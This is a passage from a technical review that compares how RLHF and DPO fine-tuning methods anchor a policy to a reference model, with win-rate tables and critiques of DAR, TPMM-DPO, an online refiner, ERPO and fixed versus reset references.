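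The anchor has little effect on most of these weights. Suppose the latest policy makes a response e²⁵ times as likely as the reference policy does, as in the Anthropic run. If DAR uses whole-response probabilities, as its formula implies, the anchor multiplies the response's weight by e^(−2.5). The response then needs a score 0.275 standard deviations above average to reach the cap, instead of 0.15.

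### How DAR performed

The main experiments cover summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model again supplied the training scores, but GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. GRPO and RLOO are reinforcement learning methods that, like DAR, compare each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. The win rates are against the starting model, averaged over three runs:

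| Method | Summarisation | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 78.5 ± 1.5 | 88.9 ± 0.4 | 83.6 ± 0.7 |
| PPO | 72.9 ± 0.9 | 80.6 ± 0.9 | 82.9 ± 0.6 |
| RLOO | 77.6 ± 0.4 | 88.0 ± 0.4 | 85.0 ± 1.0 |
| GRPO | 83.0 ± 1.0 | 86.9 ± 0.4 | 85.5 ± 0.5 |
| DAR | 98.3 ± 0.6 | 93.2 ± 0.5 | 85.8 ± 0.4 |

DAR's lead is large on summarisation, clear on helpfulness and negligible on harmlessness. It also had the highest average in a repeat of the comparison with newer models and GPT-5.1 as judge, at 82.6% against 76.7% for RLOO. These results show that DAR works well as a complete method, but they are weaker evidence about stability late in training because the table reports each method's best checkpoint.

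In the comparison with online DPO, the two methods also learned from different labels. The annotator scored each response for DAR but only picked the better of two responses for DPO. He et al. found that the scores agreed with people's preferences more often than the direct comparisons did, for example in 74% of harmlessness pairs against 67%.

A smaller experiment is closer to standard RLHF because it uses a reward model trained on human preferences. DAR won 54.2% of length-adjusted comparisons against the starting model, compared with 52.3% for RLOO and 50.5% for GRPO. Repeated supervised training on the best of four samples, the simplest relative of DAR, won 49.8%. The researchers report no win rate for that baseline on the three main tasks, where the comparison would be most relevant because DAR's weights are capped. The anchor also has much more influence in the smaller experiment because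 α and β are both 0.5.

Several further tests show what the anchor contributes:

- **Removing the reference policy.** At α = 1, responses became unnecessarily long, and 8% failed to end properly. Even the weak pull in the main experiments was therefore useful.
- **Changing the form of the loss.** A version called DAO kept the same combined anchor but used an ordinary policy gradient, and its reward collapsed during training. DAO also lacked the cap on weights, so either difference could explain the collapse. The combined anchor was not enough to prevent it.
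- **Reversing the second penalty.** In PPO, KL(πₜ ‖ π), the direction that ENPO uses, gave steadier training but a lower final reward.

He et al. also plot reward against drift and conclude that DAR gets more reward for less drift. But they measure the other methods' drift from the original model, and DAR's drift from a moving mixture of the original model and the latest policy. If a policy's KL divergence is 30 from the original model and 1 from the latest policy, DAR's weighted measure is only 3.9. The plot therefore does not show that DAR stays closer to the original model.

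### TPMM-DPO: merging the models from earlier rounds

Iterative DPO often uses the latest policy as the next reference. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) instead uses a weighted average of the parameters of every model so far, including the starting model. When the models are close together, averaging their parameters roughly averages their log-probabilities, so the resulting reference resembles a geometric mixture of their policies.

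Equal weights would slow the drift. If every round were exact and used the same rewards, the policy's total change in log-odds after T rounds would be 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T times the change from one round. That is 1.8 times after three rounds and 5.2 times after a hundred, compared with 3 and 100 times when the reference is always the latest policy.

TPMM-DPO instead learns the weights used to average the earlier models. It freezes those models and chooses the average that most strongly favours the preferred responses in the data. The weights would otherwise tend to settle on a single model, so the loss includes a bonus for spreading them out.

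Fu and Xue trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for three rounds on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. They labelled the pairs with a reward model, UltraRM, then flipped 10% of the labels at random. GPT-4.1 nano judged responses against those of the starting model. Iterative DPO won 56.8% of comparisons after the first round, before the choice of reference made any difference.

| Reference for the next round | Win rate, round 2 | Win rate, round 3 | UltraRM reward, round 3 |
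|---|---|---|---|
| Latest policy | 61.5 | 59.7 | 0.589 |
| Equal average | 62.4 | 63.7 | 0.629 |
| Learned average | 62.9 | 68.4 | 0.681 |

The averages prevented the decline in round 3. With no flipped labels, iterative DPO kept improving and reached 63.9%, which supports the explanation that using the latest policy as the reference carried label errors forward. The learned average still did better, at 70.8%. With half the labels flipped, the labels contained no information, and both methods finished near 50%.

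The experiment shows that a merged reference can work better than using the latest policy as the reference, but not that it beats a fixed one, because no run kept the starting model as the reference throughout. Fu and Xue don't report how far the policies drifted. They chose the strength of the spreading bonus from six settings using the same win rate they report as the final result, which probably inflates the learned average's lead somewhat.

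### An online refiner: correcting responses instead of limiting drift

Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, keep the original model but use it as an editor. For each response y, they do the following:

1. Give the original model the prompt and y, and ask it to copy whatever is correct and fix errors with as few changes as possible.
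2. Score the corrected response y′, and discard it unless its reward is higher than y's.
3. Add −η · log π(y′ | x) to the training loss, where η sets the strength of the pull towards the correction.

A good response needs no correction and creates almost no pull, even if the original model was very unlikely to write it. In one coding example, the policy's program failed its tests because of an indexing error. The original model fixed the error, which raised the reward from −0.3 to 1.

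Ma and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model using PPO with either the refiner, a fixed KL penalty or no restraint. The reward came from a reward model for dialogue and from unit tests for code. Under the fixed penalty, drift from the original model levelled off early and reward stopped improving. Without restraint, reward eventually fell suddenly while the KL divergence spiked. With the refiner, both reward and drift kept rising, so it prevented collapse without keeping the policy close to the original.

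Ma and colleagues deliberately raised the learning rate until PPO with a fixed penalty began to collapse, then tuned the KL weight to stabilise training. This setup was unfavourable to the fixed anchor, so the result shows that the refiner can help under those conditions, but not that a fixed anchor usually fails.

The paper also compares the refiner with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, by training a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model. Average accuracy on four tests rose from 25.2% to 29.3% with DAPO and to 33.0% with the refiner. The paper's advertised gain of 30.8% is relative to the untrained model, and the gain over DAPO is about 13%. Training with the refiner also took 48% longer.

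The refiner also adds information that a KL penalty does not. In the coding experiments, the original model's input includes the reward when it makes a correction, and the policy trains only on corrections that score higher. Some of the improvement may come from these extra checked solutions, which would help even if drift were harmless.

### Penalising drift on the prompts

*Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (Zhou, Meng and colleagues, August 2026) proposed ERPO, a method that adds a KL penalty to keep the probabilities a language model assigns to prompts near their original values. It does not directly penalise the model's responses. The model calculates a prompt's probability, like that of any text, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. ERPO also gives more weight to prompts to which the original model assigned higher probabilities.

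This was not preference-based RLHF. The researchers trained Qwen models on mathematics problems, and an automatic checker decided whether each answer was correct.

For a 7-billion-parameter model, replacing GRPO's response penalty with the prompt penalty reduced drift on prompts from 0.968 to 0.004 and increased drift on responses only from 0.060 to 0.100. The prompt penalty therefore limited drift on responses indirectly, presumably because the same parameters determine both. Training without any KL penalty failed to converge.

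Across six mathematics benchmarks and a range of sampling temperatures, ERPO averaged 33.6% accuracy, compared with 27.4% for GRPO. Part of this gap may reflect an unlucky stopping point for GRPO. In the runs whose progress the paper reports, GRPO's test accuracy fell from 73.6% at step 200 to 58.4% at step 240, when training ended, while ERPO's stayed near 78%. ERPO was ahead before the fall, but by much less. In longer runs of up to 1,000 steps, both methods got worse, GRPO more severely.

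Zhou and colleagues attribute the benefit to a more stable training environment. This is doubtful, since the training prompts come from a fixed dataset and their frequency doesn't depend on the model. A simpler possibility is that the penalty preserves the model's general knowledge of language while leaving its answers freer to change. The penalty's benefit is untested with a learned reward model, which a policy can exploit.

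### Direct comparisons of fixed and moving anchors

The most informative comparison comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained four models to write summaries and changed whether the reference stayed fixed or reset to the current policy at regular intervals. A separate "gold" reward model supplied the original preferences and judged the results. These are win rates against the dataset's own summaries:

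| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed reference | 45.9 | 68.0 | 48.5 | 71.6 |
| DPO, with resets | 45.5 | 66.6 | 49.7 | 73.4 |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| GRPO, with resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

Resets greatly improved GRPO on three of the four models but made little difference to DPO. If each period were optimized exactly, k periods with resets would give the same result as a fixed reference with KL weight β/k. Ackermann and colleagues therefore tried a range of fixed weights on the smaller Pythia model. None matched the resets, so the path of training must matter as well as the final strength of the KL penalty.

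Their explanation is that long training after each reset moves the policy to a flatter region, where small parameter changes barely affect the reward. In their measurements, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses as this happened. Resets also need many more gradient steps, so the improvement requires more computation.

The advantage did not carry over reliably to general instructions. On the AlpacaFarm dataset, resets won slightly more comparisons than a fixed KL penalty with a 0.5-billion-parameter model (17.4% versus 16.9%), but fewer with a 1.5-billion one (27.1% versus 27.6%) and a 3-billion one (49.2% versus 52.8%). Those runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, which may have been too short for resets to help.

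Two other comparisons are less informative. In *TUR-DPO* (2026), a slowly moving average beat a fixed reference by 0.4 percentage points on both school mathematics and question answering, with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In *ADPO* (Wang, 2025), a periodically updated anchor did better than a fixed one in three of four synthetic tests with noisy or shifted data, while the fixed one was slightly better when conditions changed between training and testing. The networks in *ADPO* had about 50,000 parameters and chose among four options, so the result may not apply to language models.

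One controlled summarisation test therefore gives good evidence for moving anchors, but their advantage is not consistent across experiments. That test kept its reward model fixed and collected no new preferences as the policy changed, so it did not measure how an anchor affects the preference comparisons collected later. None of these experiments compares a fixed reference, the latest policy, a geometric mixture and a merged model as anchors in the same online loop. A fair test would also need to match the long-run pull β(1 − α) where possible and measure how far every policy drifts from the original model.
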